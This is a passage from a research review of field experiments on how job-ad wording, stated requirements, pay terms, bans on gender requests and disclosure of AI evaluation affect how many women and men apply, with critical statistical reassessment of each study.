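The studies' results also conflict less than their conclusions do. The interval for the live vacancy includes increases of less than one percentage point, even when each applicant is treated as an independent observation, and the randomized experiment could have missed a five-point change in women's application rate. An increase of one or two points in the female share of applicants for a male-dominated job would be compatible with both results. It would also be compatible with the platform records if most other jobs showed almost no effect.

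## Field experiments on gendered grammar

The largest randomized tests of light edits to real job ads changed grammatical gender, not gender-coded words such as "ambitious". In Latin America, staff at a job platform edited Spanish ads so that "ingeniero" (engineer) became "ingeniera/o". In Germany, a platform changed job titles such as "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in". Like removing gender-coded words, these edits left the duties, requirements and terms of the job unchanged. The experiments covered about 4,000 vacancies at many employers, whereas He and Kang edited a single ad at one firm.

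### 2,535 ads on a Latin American platform

Del Carpio and Fujiwara worked with Get on Board, a platform for technology jobs whose staff check every ad before it goes online. Between April and November 2020, employers submitted 2,535 ads. For each one, a random draw with even odds decided whether staff would also remove the generic masculine.

Staff rephrased the sentence where they could. For example, "si eres dinámico" (if you are dynamic) became "si eres una persona dinámica" (if you are a dynamic person), because "persona" can refer to anyone. Otherwise they gave both forms, with the feminine first. Employers could refuse the edit but did so for only two of the 1,242 ads selected. Job seekers didn't know about the experiment and would naturally have assumed each employer had chosen its own wording.

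The researchers left out ads that had no similar ads to compare them with. The remaining 2,201 ads came from 792 companies and drew 104,680 applications. On average, women made up 14.6 percent of the applicants for an unedited ad. Editing changed this share by −0.001, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point, with a standard error of 0.0069. The 95 percent confidence interval is:

−0.001 ± 1.96 × 0.0069 = −0.0145 to 0.0125

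The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 1.3. The average ad drew 47 applicants, so even a 1.3-point rise would add less than one woman per ad if the total stayed the same. The four-point rise that He and Kang reported is well outside this range, although they changed different words in a different industry.

The result is less decisive for the ads that editing made neutral. About 44 percent of the unedited ads already had no gendered words in the title or in the description of the job and its requirements, partly because half of all titles were in English. Editing raised that share to about 85 percent, so it made these sections neutral in only about four ads out of ten. For those ads, the interval runs from about −3.5 to +3.2 points, assuming that changes elsewhere in the ad had no effect. A thorough edit could therefore still have a moderate benefit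 that this experiment did not detect.

### When neighboring ads change too

Ads that stand out could gain even if the average effect is zero. To test this, Del Carpio and Fujiwara identified each ad's neighbors, the ads a job seeker would probably have seen next to it. People on Get on Board mostly search by job title, and the site lists similar titles roughly by date, in the same order for everyone. The researchers sorted the ads into 16 groups of similar titles and counted two ads as neighbors if they were in the same group and appeared no more than three days apart. For example, suppose an employer advertised for a designer on May 25, and seven other designer ads appeared between May 22 and May 28. If staff had edited three of those seven, 43 percent of the ad's neighbors were edited.

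This percentage is also random, because a separate coin toss decided each neighbor's wording. The employer, the job and the ad's own coin toss don't affect it, but the number of neighbors changes how likely a low percentage is. With four neighbors, the tosses can fall in 16 equally likely ways, and in five of them staff edit at most one neighbor, so there is a 31 percent chance that a third or fewer are edited. With 20 neighbors, that chance is only 6 percent. The researchers adjusted for this difference.

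They then estimated the effect of editing separately for the quarter of ads with the fewest edited neighbors, the middle half, and the quarter with the most. The table shows how many percentage points the female share of applicants was above or below that of an unedited ad with few edited neighbors.

| Edited neighbors, on average | Unedited ad | Edited ad | Effect of editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
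| About 20% | 0 | +3.7 | +3.7 (0.8 to 6.6) |
| About 50% | +2.1 | +0.5 | −1.6 (−3.4 to 0.2) |
| About 80% | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 (−3.4 to 1.6) |

Where staff had edited few of the neighboring ads, editing an ad raised the female share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, from 14.6 percent. An estimated 21 percent more women and 7 percent fewer men applied. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but together they would raise the share from 14.6 percent to about 18.2 percent, with most of the rise coming from additional women. Applicant quality, which the platform scored by how employers had treated applicants' earlier applications, stayed about the same.

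The gain disappeared where staff had edited at least half of the neighboring ads. The signaling explanation predicts this because, as in the Bayes example, neutral wording reveals little about an employer once nearly everyone uses it. Edited ads don't seem to have taken women away from other employers, since unedited ads did no worse when more of their neighbors were edited.

The female share of applicants was 0.7 percentage points lower for an edited ad among mostly edited ads than for an unedited ad among mostly unedited ones. This comparison is the most useful one for anyone thinking of changing a whole job market. A platform that edits every ad therefore shouldn't expect to attract more women, though an employer who adopts neutral grammar before its competitors may. By contrast, when China and Austria banned open requests for men, the share of women rose among applicants in China and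 hires in Austria for the kinds of ads that had made such requests. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that those requests were more informative than gendered grammar because fewer ads contained them.

The experiment measured only short-term effects. Over several years, neutral ads might persuade more women to train for technology jobs, which could raise applications even if no single ad stood out. The researchers also did not test a rule that applied to all ads, and 97.3 percent of the edited ads had at least one unedited neighbor.

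#### How much weight the 3.7 points can bear

The gain among ads with few edited neighbors is much less certain than the average effect of zero. The 2023 version of the paper, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, used the same experiment but reported a larger female share for jobs that were not remote, in fields where women's participation was "not too low". The 2026 version finds no clear difference between remote and other jobs and bases its main result on neighboring ads. When Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2020) registered the experiment under the same title, they listed the number, quality and gender of applicants as the outcomes of interest in their summary, which did not mention neighbors. Researchers who divide their data in several ways are more likely to find a group with a significant effect by chance.

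The researchers ran a good test of whether chance could explain the pattern. They replaced each ad's real neighbors with similar ads posted about a month later, which its readers couldn't have seen beside it. If something about the job titles had produced the original result, it should have appeared in this test too, but editing had no clear effect at any level. The original result also weakened when they counted ads posted further apart as neighbors.

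In another check, the researchers defined neighbors by field, since Get on Board also lets people browse 12 broad fields, such as programming and design. The gain fell to 2.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. They point out that fewer people browse this way, so they would expect a weaker result.

The gain also disappears suspiciously fast as the share of edited ads rises. About 11 percent of unedited ads had a neutral Spanish title, compared with about 52 percent of edited ads. About 19 percent of the titles in a list would therefore have been neutral if staff had edited 20 percent of the ads, and about 32 percent if they had edited half. It is hard to see why a neutral title would stop being a useful signal when the share of neutral titles rises from a fifth to a third. In the Bayes example, neutral wording lost its value only after spreading from about a third of employers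 to nearly all of them. The real decline is probably more gradual, which would mean that the 3.7-point estimate is too high, the negative estimates are too low, or both.

### Women in technology compare two ads

In a 2022 survey of 546 women, Del Carpio and Fujiwara also tested whether neutral grammar has more effect when readers can compare it with the masculine form. The women were graduates of Laboratoria, a nonprofit that had trained them for technology jobs. Each read one masculine and one neutral ad in random order. The researchers also randomly varied whether the job was remote and whether the ad included a diversity statement. The women had some reason to answer honestly, because Laboratoria would use their answers to improve its job recommendations.

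Neutral language raised the women's stated likelihood of applying by about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Remote work raised it by nearly a full point, and the diversity statement made no difference. The effect of neutral language depended heavily on whether a woman had already seen another ad.

| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Effect of neutral language in the first ad | Effect in the second ad |
|---|---|---|
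| Likelihood of applying | −0.27 | +1.28 |
| Appeal of the job | +0.15 | +0.94 |
| Inclusive culture | +0.49 | +2.07 |
| "Looking for someone like me" | +0.64 | +0.80 |

In the first ad women read, neutral language improved their view of the company's culture but made them no more likely to say they would apply. In the second, it had a clear effect on both. Among ads for in-person jobs without a diversity statement, the masculine version scored about 5.1 for likelihood of applying, whether it came first or second. The neutral version scored 4.8 when it came first and 6.4 when it followed a masculine ad. The contrast made the neutral ad more attractive without hurting the masculine one. Similarly, unedited ads on Get on Board didn't lose female applicants when nearby ads were edited.

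This supports the idea that neutral grammar works by standing out, but the contrast might either lead readers to conclude that few employers write like this or simply make them notice the wording for the first time. Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Some women may also have spotted the difference between the ads and guessed what the survey was about. The researchers reply that guessing should have raised the ratings of ads with a diversity statement as well. That is a fair point, but the survey still measured only the women's stated interest.

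### Three characters in a German job title

Gorny and colleagues changed even less of the ad, only the job title. Between September 2021 and November 2022, the German platform Workwise randomly gave ads for full-time jobs either a masculine title or one ending in ":in". The changed titles appeared in the copies of ads that Workwise places on partner websites, which bring in about 60 percent of its traffic. Of the 2,051 vacancies in the experiment, 1,898 went online.

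The researchers chose three fields with different shares of women. The table shows their statistical model's estimate of how many more women applied per ad when the title was gender-fair.

| Field | Ads | Women among workers | Change in applications from women | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 648 | 16% | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| Business and management | 701 | 44% | +2.4 | 0.046 |
| Marketing and sales | 549 | 54% | −0.9 | 0.41 |
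| All three | 1,898 | | +0.4 | 0.58 |

In business and management, ads with masculine titles drew an average of 4.9 women, so Gorny and colleagues describe the gain from gender-fair titles as roughly 50 percent. They found no average effect in IT or marketing and none when they pooled the three fields. Men's applications did not fall in any field, although the 178 people with hiring experience whom the researchers surveyed predicted that gender-fair titles would attract women but put men off.

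#### Why the gain may be smaller than 50 percent

The figure of 2.4 comes from a Tobit model, which suits outcomes that can't fall below zero. The model assumes that every ad has an underlying level of attractiveness to women. If this level is below zero, the ad gets no female applicants, and raising it slightly may not attract any. The 2.4 is a change in the underlying level, so the average change in actual applications must be smaller.

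A common approximation multiplies the estimate by the proportion of ads with at least one female applicant. Across the three fields, this was about 71 percent:

0.71 × 2.39 = 1.7 additional women per ad

That is an increase of about 35 percent. It would still be a large effect for a change of three characters, but the estimate is very uncertain. On the model's scale, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 4.7, which means anything from almost no increase to nearly doubling the original number of women.

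#### One field out of three

If gender-fair titles had no effect anywhere, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 in at least one of three independent tests would be:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14

The result for business and management doesn't meet the p-value threshold of 0.017 that a simple correction for three tests would require. Without adjustments for the company and the content of the ad, it doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold either. The gain in business was significantly larger than the change in marketing, but not significantly larger than the change in IT.

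Gorny and Nieken (2021) registered the trial for *Gender-Fair Framing of Job Titles* in the month data collection began, with separate treatments in each field, so they didn't choose the fields after seeing the results. But they didn't specify which field would show the largest effect. Their signaling model can explain a gain in business by assuming that women there are unsure what to expect from employers, and it could have explained a gain in IT by making the same assumption about women in IT.

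Two other results point the same way, but neither is conclusive. Ads in business and management with gender-fair titles drew about 40 percent more clicks from women. This is consistent with a real effect, but the clicks came from the same ads as the applications, so an unusually attractive set of vacancies could have raised both. In IT, gender-fair titles drew more applications from women for jobs at companies outside the IT industry, where women may have been less pessimistic about the culture. That result has a p-value of 0.057, and the researchers looked for it only after their planned analysis.

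Gorny and colleagues also ran a laboratory study in which 136 students chose among job titles while a camera tracked their eyes. In business and management, women clicked on gender-fair titles more often but didn't spend a larger share of their time looking at them. The researchers take this as evidence that women were judging the employer and not just noticing an unusual title. In IT, men clicked on gender-fair titles less often but were no less likely to shortlist the jobs.

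In the Latin American data, Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no effect for job titles that attract relatively few women, such as full-stack developer, even when few neighbors were edited. For titles that attract more women, they estimated an effect of 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1. These results fit the German finding that grammar does little in the most male-dominated jobs, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

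Martin Trenkle, one of the three authors, works for Workwise. The company earns a fee only when an employer fills a vacancy, so it benefits if employers believe it knows a cheap way to attract applicants. Registration and random assignment limit how far this interest could have shaped the results, and the researchers report the average effect of zero. Repeating the experiment in business and management on another platform would be the best way to find out whether the gain is real.

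### Feminine endings on StepStone

Records from a much larger German platform show a similar pattern for views. In *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, the linguists Dominik Hetjens and Stefan Hartmann compared 256,934 StepStone listings from 2020 to 2022, each with at least 100 views. StepStone supplied the number of views by registered women and men, taking gender from their profiles or guessing it with software.

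Nearly nine in ten of the German-language listings Hetjens and Hartmann studied used a masculine title with a note that the job is open to all genders, usually "(m/w/d)" for male, female and diverse. Women made up a larger share of viewers when the title contained the feminine ending "-in", even after adjusting for differences between eight job sectors. For titles with a symbol before the ending, as in "Lehrer:in" (teacher), the odds that a viewer was a woman were about 23 percent higher. In a sector where women would otherwise account for 40 percent of views, that would raise their share to about 45 percent.

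A bare asterisk, as in "Lehrer\*", was associated with a much smaller difference, equivalent to a rise from 40 to just under 42 percent. The asterisk is the best-known symbol of gender-sensitive language in Germany, so readers should be able to infer at least as much about an employer's attitudes from it as from a colon. If women were responding only to what the symbol implies about the employer, the difference for the bare asterisk should have been larger. This suggests that naming women in the title matters too, which is closer to the belonging explanation.

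These are correlations, and the jobs could explain them. An employer might use the feminine form "Sekretärin" (secretary) because most secretaries are women. The results for neutral forms show how such comparisons can mislead. Neutral forms were associated with a high share of female viewers in health care, because many of the ads were for a "Pflegekraft" (nurse), and with a low share in logistics, because many were for a "Fachkraft" (skilled worker) in a warehouse.

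Hetjens and Hartmann therefore looked at nursing jobs separately, and titles with explicit feminine forms still had a larger share of female viewers than "Pflegekraft". This rules out differences between occupations as an explanation, but not differences between employers. A city hospital, for example, might both write "Pfleger:in" and attract more women for other reasons. Hetjens and Hartmann warn against a causal reading. Their study also can't show whether anyone applied, because it counts views.

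StepStone's records, like the German experiment, suggest that women notice feminine endings. But they can't strengthen the case for a 50 percent gain in applications or show what would happen if every listing used the same form.

### What carries over to English

Most English nouns have no gender, so an English ad for a "software engineer" is already as neutral as the edited Spanish and German ads. Del Carpio and Fujiwara place English in the "middle of the spectrum" between languages like Finnish, which make no gender distinctions, and languages like Spanish, in which every noun has a gender. The closest English equivalents to their edit are neutral job titles and pronouns, which most employers probably use already. Those that don't have good reason to start, because women reacted badly to male-only pronouns in Rosenberger and Claypool's experiment.

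At Get on Board, when few neighboring ads were edited, ads with English titles gained about as much from editing as ads with Spanish titles. Staff left the English titles unchanged, but 80 percent of these ads had their main text in Spanish, and staff edited that text. The result suggests that wording below the title can matter, but not that editing an English ad would.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about gender-coded words, which readers are less likely to notice than grammatical gender. If changing grammatical gender had no average effect on who applied, replacing "ambitious" with "motivated" is unlikely to do more as a signal. It could still affect who applies in other ways, for example by making the job sound less demanding, as may have happened with He and Kang's ad.

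The finding about neighboring ads matters for designing experiments in any language. Most earlier experiments on job ads involved a single employer, so nearly all the competing ads stayed the same. If an investment firm attracts more women by dropping "entrepreneurial spirit" while its rivals keep the phrase, that doesn't show what would happen if every firm dropped it. To find out, researchers would have to edit the ads of many employers and vary how many edited ads each job seeker sees.

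## Field experiments and reforms that changed what the ad says

The Spanish and German experiments changed only the grammar of job ads. Other researchers changed the facts in an ad, or how clearly it stated them, and counted who applied. Some of these changes narrowed the gender gap in applications. Others attracted as many extra men as women, and a few reduced the number of women who applied.

### Requirements

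According to a popular claim, men apply for a job when they meet 60 percent of the requirements, while women apply only when they meet all of them. If that were true, employers could attract more women by listing fewer requirements. The claim comes from an internal Hewlett-Packard report, and Sheryl Sandberg cited it in *Lean In*. Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022), in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, point out that the report contains no figures to support it.

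#### Asking for less at Uber

In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) tested this idea on more than 600 corporate jobs at Uber. Between August and December 2018, about 60,000 visitors to the company's careers site saw either the original ads or edited ones, chosen at random. Each visitor saw only original or only edited ads, and recruiters couldn't easily tell which version an applicant had read.

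The edits affected only the list of qualifications (Abraham, 2018, *Job Credentials in the Labor Market*). The researchers deleted optional qualifications such as "PhD preferred" and adjectives such as "excellent" before "coding skills". They also reworded vague demands such as "think like your enemy". Deleting "excellent" is close to a word-level edit, but it makes the job sound less demanding, which may matter more than any link between the word and gender. The experiment can't show how much each kind of edit contributed.

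The edited ads drew 7 percent more applications, with similar increases from women and men, so the female share stayed about the same. Even if women had sent half of the extra applications, a female share of 30 percent would have risen only to 31.3 percent.

The edit also attracted less-skilled women and lost some highly skilled ones, while the additional men came from all skill levels. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) summarizes an earlier version of the Uber study, in which the women who answered the original ads were significantly more skilled than the men, but this difference disappeared with the edited ads.

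This may be because optional qualifications are useful to the people who have them. A woman with a doctorate who reads "PhD preferred" learns she has an advantage over most applicants. Without that line, she may think the job is too junior for her or that her doctorate won't count. An employer that wants more highly qualified women could lose some of them by shortening its list of optional qualifications.

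The experiment could still have missed a change of one or two percentage points in the female share. Abraham calculated that about 9,000 applicants would be enough to rule out a change of more than roughly 3 points. Some employers would welcome even a one- or two-point increase from such an easy edit. Some visitors had probably also seen the original ad on a site such as LinkedIn before they read the edited one, which would make any effect look smaller.

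#### Making the bar clear

Coffman and colleagues kept the requirements as they were and stated them more clearly. They start from a simple model of the decision to apply. Let *P* be the chance an applicant thinks she has of getting the job, *A*₁ its value to her, *A*₀ her position if she applies and fails, *c* the cost of applying and *A* her position if she doesn't apply. She applies if:

*P* × *A*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *A*₀ − *c* ≥ *A*

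Suppose a promotion is worth $5,000 to a woman, applying takes time worth $500, and a failed application otherwise leaves her where she was. She should apply if she thinks her chance of getting it is at least 10 percent.

That chance depends on how good she thinks she is and how good she thinks an applicant has to be. The researchers found that in fields associated with men, women rated their own abilities lower than men did. Women also thought the bar was higher for everyone, even when the researchers held self-assessments constant.

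Stating a job's real requirement in the ad can encourage qualified people to apply and discourage unqualified ones. For example, a job might require a test score of 70. A woman who scored 75 doesn't apply because she thinks the employer wants 80, while a man who scored 65 applies because he thinks 60 is enough. If the ad states the requirement, she applies and he doesn't, so the employer still gets one applicant, but a qualified one.

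Coffman and colleagues tested this on an employment website where job seekers could apply for a more advanced job. When the requirements were vague, only 6 percent of qualified women applied. Clearer requirements raised that share by 28 percentage points and narrowed the gap between qualified women and men. This effect is far larger than any that researchers have found for gender-coded words.

Other employers may not see such a large gain, because the baseline of 6 percent left a lot of room for improvement. In the researchers' separate experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, qualified women were only slightly less willing to apply than qualified men, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so there was little gap for clearer requirements to close.

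#### Skills, behavior and masculine identities

Nicks and colleagues, at the Behavioural Insights Team in the UK, compared three ways of stating the same five requirements. They showed each of 10,468 people one version of a fictional ad. The participants were looking for work, had looked in the past year or planned to look within two years. The table shows how the versions described two of the requirements.

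| Version | Leadership | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Specific behavior | "You have managed a team of at least two other people" | "regular contact with colleagues, clients or customers" |
| General skill | "Good leadership skills" | "Great communication skills" |
| Masculine identity | "Natural leader" | "Very confident communicator" |

Each requirement in the masculine version included a word from Gaucher and colleagues' list. The researchers expected this version to put women off partly because it described what a person is instead of what she does. They cite research suggesting that "be a scientist" is less welcoming to young women than "do science".

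Across the three versions, men were more willing to apply than women with similar qualifications, but the gap was much smaller than in the Hewlett-Packard story. Men applied when they met 52.1 percent of the requirements and women when they met 55.7 percent. If the five requirements count equally, that is 2.6 requirements for men and 2.8 for women.

Better qualified women and men were equally willing to apply. Among less qualified people, men were more willing because they were more likely than similar women to think they met the requirements overall. This difference may therefore lead employers to miss few strong candidates, even if fewer women apply.

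The experiment is less informative about how best to word a requirement. Participants didn't find the specific version, which was meant to be the clearest, less ambiguous than the other two, so the researchers couldn't tell whether clarity would have narrowed the gap. This doesn't contradict the result from the employment website, where clearer text did narrow the gap. The masculine version also isn't a clean test of gender-coded words, since someone can have good leadership skills without considering herself a natural leader.

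Nicks and colleagues found that women rated themselves higher on the individual requirements than on the list as a whole. Employers might therefore help by asking readers to check the requirements one by one before deciding whether to apply, although the researchers didn't test this. All their results concern stated interest in a fictional job.

### Pay and hours

Pay is literally competitive if workers earn more by outperforming their colleagues. In *Do Competitive Workplaces Deter Female Workers?*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2015) randomly offered almost 9,000 job seekers different pay schemes and recorded who applied.

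In a field experiment by Flory and colleagues, women were more likely than men to avoid jobs in which pay depended on individual competition. The 2010 version of the paper reports that this gap was smaller when the job involved teamwork or a task associated with women, and that it varied with the local labor market. According to Coffman and colleagues, uncertain pay and a more "male-typed" job also put off women more than men in the experiment.

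An employer that pays by rank could delete "competitive" from its ad and keep the pay scheme. If the ad still described the scheme, women who dislike it would have the same reason not to apply. If it didn't, they might apply and then withdraw when they found out. Removing their reason would require changing the scheme, which a writing tool can't do.

A single phrase can still matter if it tells readers something new. In *Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?*, Leibbrandt and List (2012) studied nearly 2,500 job seekers and varied whether the employer said wages were negotiable. When the employer did not say this, men were more likely to ask for more money, and women were more likely to signal that they would accept less. When it did, the difference disappeared and even tended to reverse.

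The phrase also affected who applied. Men, unlike women, preferred jobs in which the rules for setting wages were unclear, so the gender gap was much larger for those jobs. Adding "salary negotiable" is as easy as replacing "ambitious" with "motivated", but readers learn from it how the employer sets pay. A clear rule narrowed the gap, as it did with the requirements on the employment website.

A field experiment at the German unit of a large European technology company produced mixed evidence on whether advertising flexible hours attracts women. Women might be expected to favor such hours because they do more unpaid care work, and platform records link family-friendly terms to workforces with more women. For 12 months, the researchers posted each of the unit's science and technology vacancies three times, at ten-day intervals, and randomly varied which features of the job the ad emphasized.

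Emphasizing flexibility brought more applications for entry-level jobs from both women and men. Emphasizing career advancement brought more applications from men for those jobs and attracted more well-qualified people. An employer that highlights promotion prospects may therefore get better applicants but a smaller share of women.

Nicks and colleagues chose the phrase "Happy to talk flexible working" for their fictional ad because an earlier trial by their organization had found that it affected women's and men's application rates equally. In that trial, the phrase made the job slightly less attractive to both. A vague offer to talk may suggest that flexibility isn't guaranteed. Neither result rules out a larger benefit for women from specific terms, such as a four-day week or fixed school hours, especially in jobs that rarely offer them.

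### Requests for women or men

Until recently, employers in some countries could say in a job ad that they wanted a man or a woman. Kuhn and Shen (2021), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, studied a Chinese job board that banned such requests. David Card, Fabrizio Colella and Rafael Lalive studied a 2005 reform that effectively ended the practice in Austria. Before the changes, employers asked for men in 12.5 percent of the Chinese ads and 20 percent of the Austrian ones.

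The ads that lost their gender requests weren't chosen at random, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. For example, if women's share of applicants rises from 20 to 30 percent for jobs that used to ask for men, and from 45 to 47 percent for jobs that didn't, the estimated effect of the ban is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

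As Del Carpio and Fujiwara summarize the results, ending requests for men raised women's share of applicants in China and of hires in Austria. The Austrian result matters because employers who are banned from stating a preference can still act on it. If they had kept rejecting every woman, the reform would have wasted women's time. Since more women were hired, at least some employers must have been willing to consider them all along.

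#### Why a ban can work when every employer obeys it

Neutral Spanish grammar stopped attracting additional women once most neighboring ads used it, but these bans worked even though they covered an entire job board and an entire country. Based on Coffman and colleagues' model, the reason may be that a woman who sees a request for men can infer that her chance of getting the job is close to zero, while a masculine noun ending is much weaker evidence.

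Suppose a woman thinks she has a 5 percent chance with employers who ask for men and a 40 percent chance with the others, and applies whenever her chance is at least 10 percent. In a market like the Chinese one, where 12.5 percent of ads ask for men, she ignores one ad in eight. After the ban she can't tell the two kinds of employer apart, so she gives every ad the average chance:

0.125 × 5% + 0.875 × 40% = 35.6%

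With the ban, she applies to all of them. It slightly lowers her hopes for the employers who never asked for men, but not enough to stop her from applying. If most employers had asked for men, the average would be much lower, and a ban might discourage her from applying anywhere.

A large effect on the targeted ads can still have a modest effect on the market overall. If women's share rose by 8 points in one-eighth of all ads and stayed the same elsewhere, the average across ads would rise by one point. By the same reasoning, ending requests for women in ads could bring in men who had not bothered to apply.

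### Diversity statements and recruiting aimed at one group

An employer can also say that it wants a more diverse workforce. Such statements were popular in the Latin American choice experiment, but the field evidence is mixed, and the clearest results concern race. Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Workplace Diversity*, varied the recruiting materials of a financial services company with more than 10,000 employees. Explicitly signaling an interest in employee diversity more than doubled interest among racial minority candidates and made them more likely to apply and to be selected.

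A standard equal opportunity statement can have the opposite effect. In *Do Equal Employment Opportunity Statements Backfire?* (2018), Leibbrandt and List found that including one in US job ads made members of racial minorities less willing to apply. The two messages may sound similar to the employer, but readers may take the standard statement as tokenism because it is boilerplate and doesn't express an interest in particular people. Neither result shows how women would react to a statement about gender.

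Recruiting aimed at women can also fail after they apply. Fleischman and Saxena (2025) worked with a firm in Malawi that advertised specifically to women in some areas but not others. The women who applied were equally skilled in both sets of areas, yet the firm hired fewer women where it had used the targeted advertising, a harm that counting applicants alone would have missed. Since skill doesn't explain the difference, the result suggests that something about the campaign changed how the firm judged the women.

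#### Photographs and facts in social work

A UK experiment tried to attract men to a job done mostly by women, which lets us compare the belonging and information explanations for men. In *Breaking Gender Barriers*, Delfino (2021) varied the recruitment messages for a national social work program, including whether the photograph showed a male or a female social worker. In a separate survey, the photograph shifted readers' estimates of the gender balance by an average of 6 percentage points.

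The male photograph didn't raise men's applications, although it should have if men avoid social work because they don't expect to belong. A further experiment with the same organization had the same result. Women were 7.5 percent less likely to apply when the photograph showed a man.

The other change was to add a figure about how earlier workers had performed. Some readers learned that 66 percent of an earlier group had earned the highest scores for their work with clients, while others saw 89 percent, from a different year. Both figures were true. Men who saw the lower figure were 14 percent more likely to apply than men who saw the higher one. They were also 9 percent more likely to apply than men who saw no figure, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

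A less impressive record attracted more men. Delfino's surveys suggest that readers thought talent mattered where past results were mixed, but mattered little where nearly everyone did well. The men who applied after seeing the lower figure had better qualifications, and those the program hired performed better over the next two years. Women's applications didn't change on average.

These results favor the information explanation over the belonging explanation, at least for men entering a female-dominated job. Women's reaction to the male photograph fits the belonging explanation better, since the photograph made the job look less like one for women. But removing "ambitious" from an ad gives readers a much weaker hint about who works there than a photograph showing a worker's gender.

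### Saying that a language model will judge the application

Employers increasingly use AI to assess applicants, and a job ad can disclose this. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) tested the effect of such disclosure on 1,191 people in the UK. Each participant wrote a short application about their performance on an arithmetic task. They then decided whether to apply under four arrangements, which differed in whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the application and whether the scorer was given the other's score as advice.

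Applicants received £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise. People who didn't apply received £4. Applying therefore paid more, on average, for people with more than a 25 percent chance of ranking first.

| Who scored the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
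| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the person with GPT-4o lowered the application rate by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 percentage points among men. Both declines are statistically significant. The sample had almost equal numbers of women and men, so women's share of applicants would fall from 49.7 to 48.6 percent.

Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effect was stronger for women, but the evidence for that is weak. The declines for women and men differ by 1.4 points. The p-values for each decline imply that the standard error of this difference is about 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. The experiment shows that evaluation by a language model put people off, but not whether it put women off more than men.

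The researchers also measured how much participants liked competition by letting them choose between a fixed payment for each sum and a larger one that only the best of four would receive. About 37 percent of men and 31 percent of women chose to compete. Among those who didn't, GPT-4o lowered applications by 4.5 points for men and 4.2 for women. It hardly affected applications from competitive men. Applications from competitive women fell by 5.4 points, but this group was small and the decline wasn't significant.

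GPT-4o scored the women who avoided competition higher than any other group, but they were the least likely to know their own strengths and expected to do worse than they did. An employer using the model would have lost some of the people the model would have rated highest. Hiding applicants' gender from the scorer did not significantly change anyone's decision about whether to compete.

#### The opposite result for a real job

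An earlier field experiment found that AI evaluation attracted women. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States, and 726 people expressed interest. The researchers invited them to answer interview questions online and randomly told some that AI software would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would.

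When candidates expected a hiring team, 52 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men completed the interview. When they expected AI, the completion rate was about 18 percentage points higher for women and about 13 points lower for men. Women made up 29 percent of those who completed the interview in the AI group and 22 percent in the hiring-team group. The changes in completion rates were significant, but the difference in the female share was not (p = 0.11), because only about a quarter of the candidates were women.

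In both experiments, men were less willing to be judged by AI. The results for women differed, perhaps because the women had different reasons to distrust human evaluators. In a survey of 129 people in the US technology workforce, Avery and colleagues found that women expected more bias from a human evaluator than from AI, while men expected no difference. Women applying to a technology company may have experienced such bias before. In the UK experiment, the evaluators were strangers scoring a few paragraphs about arithmetic, and no company with a reputation was involved.

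Timing may also matter. Avery and colleagues ran their experiment between November 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few applicants had used a language model. Many people have since seen these models make mistakes. Because the two experiments conflict, an employer can't tell from them whether announcing AI evaluation will raise or lower the share of women among its applicants, but the announcement will probably affect who applies.

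### What each change did to the applicant pool

Changing what an ad says can attract more applicants without changing the gender mix, as cutting qualifications did at Uber. A clearer requirement can also change the mix but leave the total about the same, by attracting more qualified women and fewer unqualified men. The table shows effects on applications, except for the Austrian row, which covers hires.

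| What changed | Effect on women | Effect on men | Effect on the female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer optional qualifications at Uber (Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein) | More applied, but some highly skilled women were lost | More applied, at all skill levels | Little or no change |
| Clearer requirements (Coffman and colleagues) | Many more qualified women applied | Gap between qualified men and women narrowed | Up among qualified applicants |
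| Pay based on individual competition (Flory and colleagues) | Strongly put off | Less put off | Down |
| Unclear whether wages are negotiable (Leibbrandt and List) | Less attracted than men | Preferred the unclear rule | Down |
| Flexibility emphasized, German technology company | More applied for entry-level jobs | More applied for entry-level jobs | Unclear, since both groups grew |
| Requests for men ended, China (Kuhn and Shen) | Larger share of applicants | Smaller share of applicants | Up for jobs that had asked for men |
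| Requests for men ended, Austria (Card and colleagues) | Larger share of hires | Smaller share of hires | Up among hires for jobs that had asked for men |
| Photograph of a man instead of a woman, social work (Delfino) | 7.5% fewer applied | No change | Down |
| Lower past success rate instead of a higher one, social work (Delfino) | No change on average | 14% more applied | Down, as the employer intended |
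| GPT-4o instead of a person as evaluator, UK experiment (Irlenbusch and colleagues) | Down 4.6 points | Down 3.2 points | Down about 1 point, within chance |
| AI instead of a hiring team as evaluator, US web developer job (Avery and colleagues) | Completion up about 18 points | Completion down about 13 points | 29% instead of 22%, not statistically significant |

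## How language models write job ads and what debiasing does to the text

Most research on model-written job ads measures the text, not who applies. Researchers count gendered words in a model's output, change the prompt or the model, and count again. One large experiment showed model-written drafts to real job seekers, but it didn't test debiasing.

### GPT-3 as a writer of job ads

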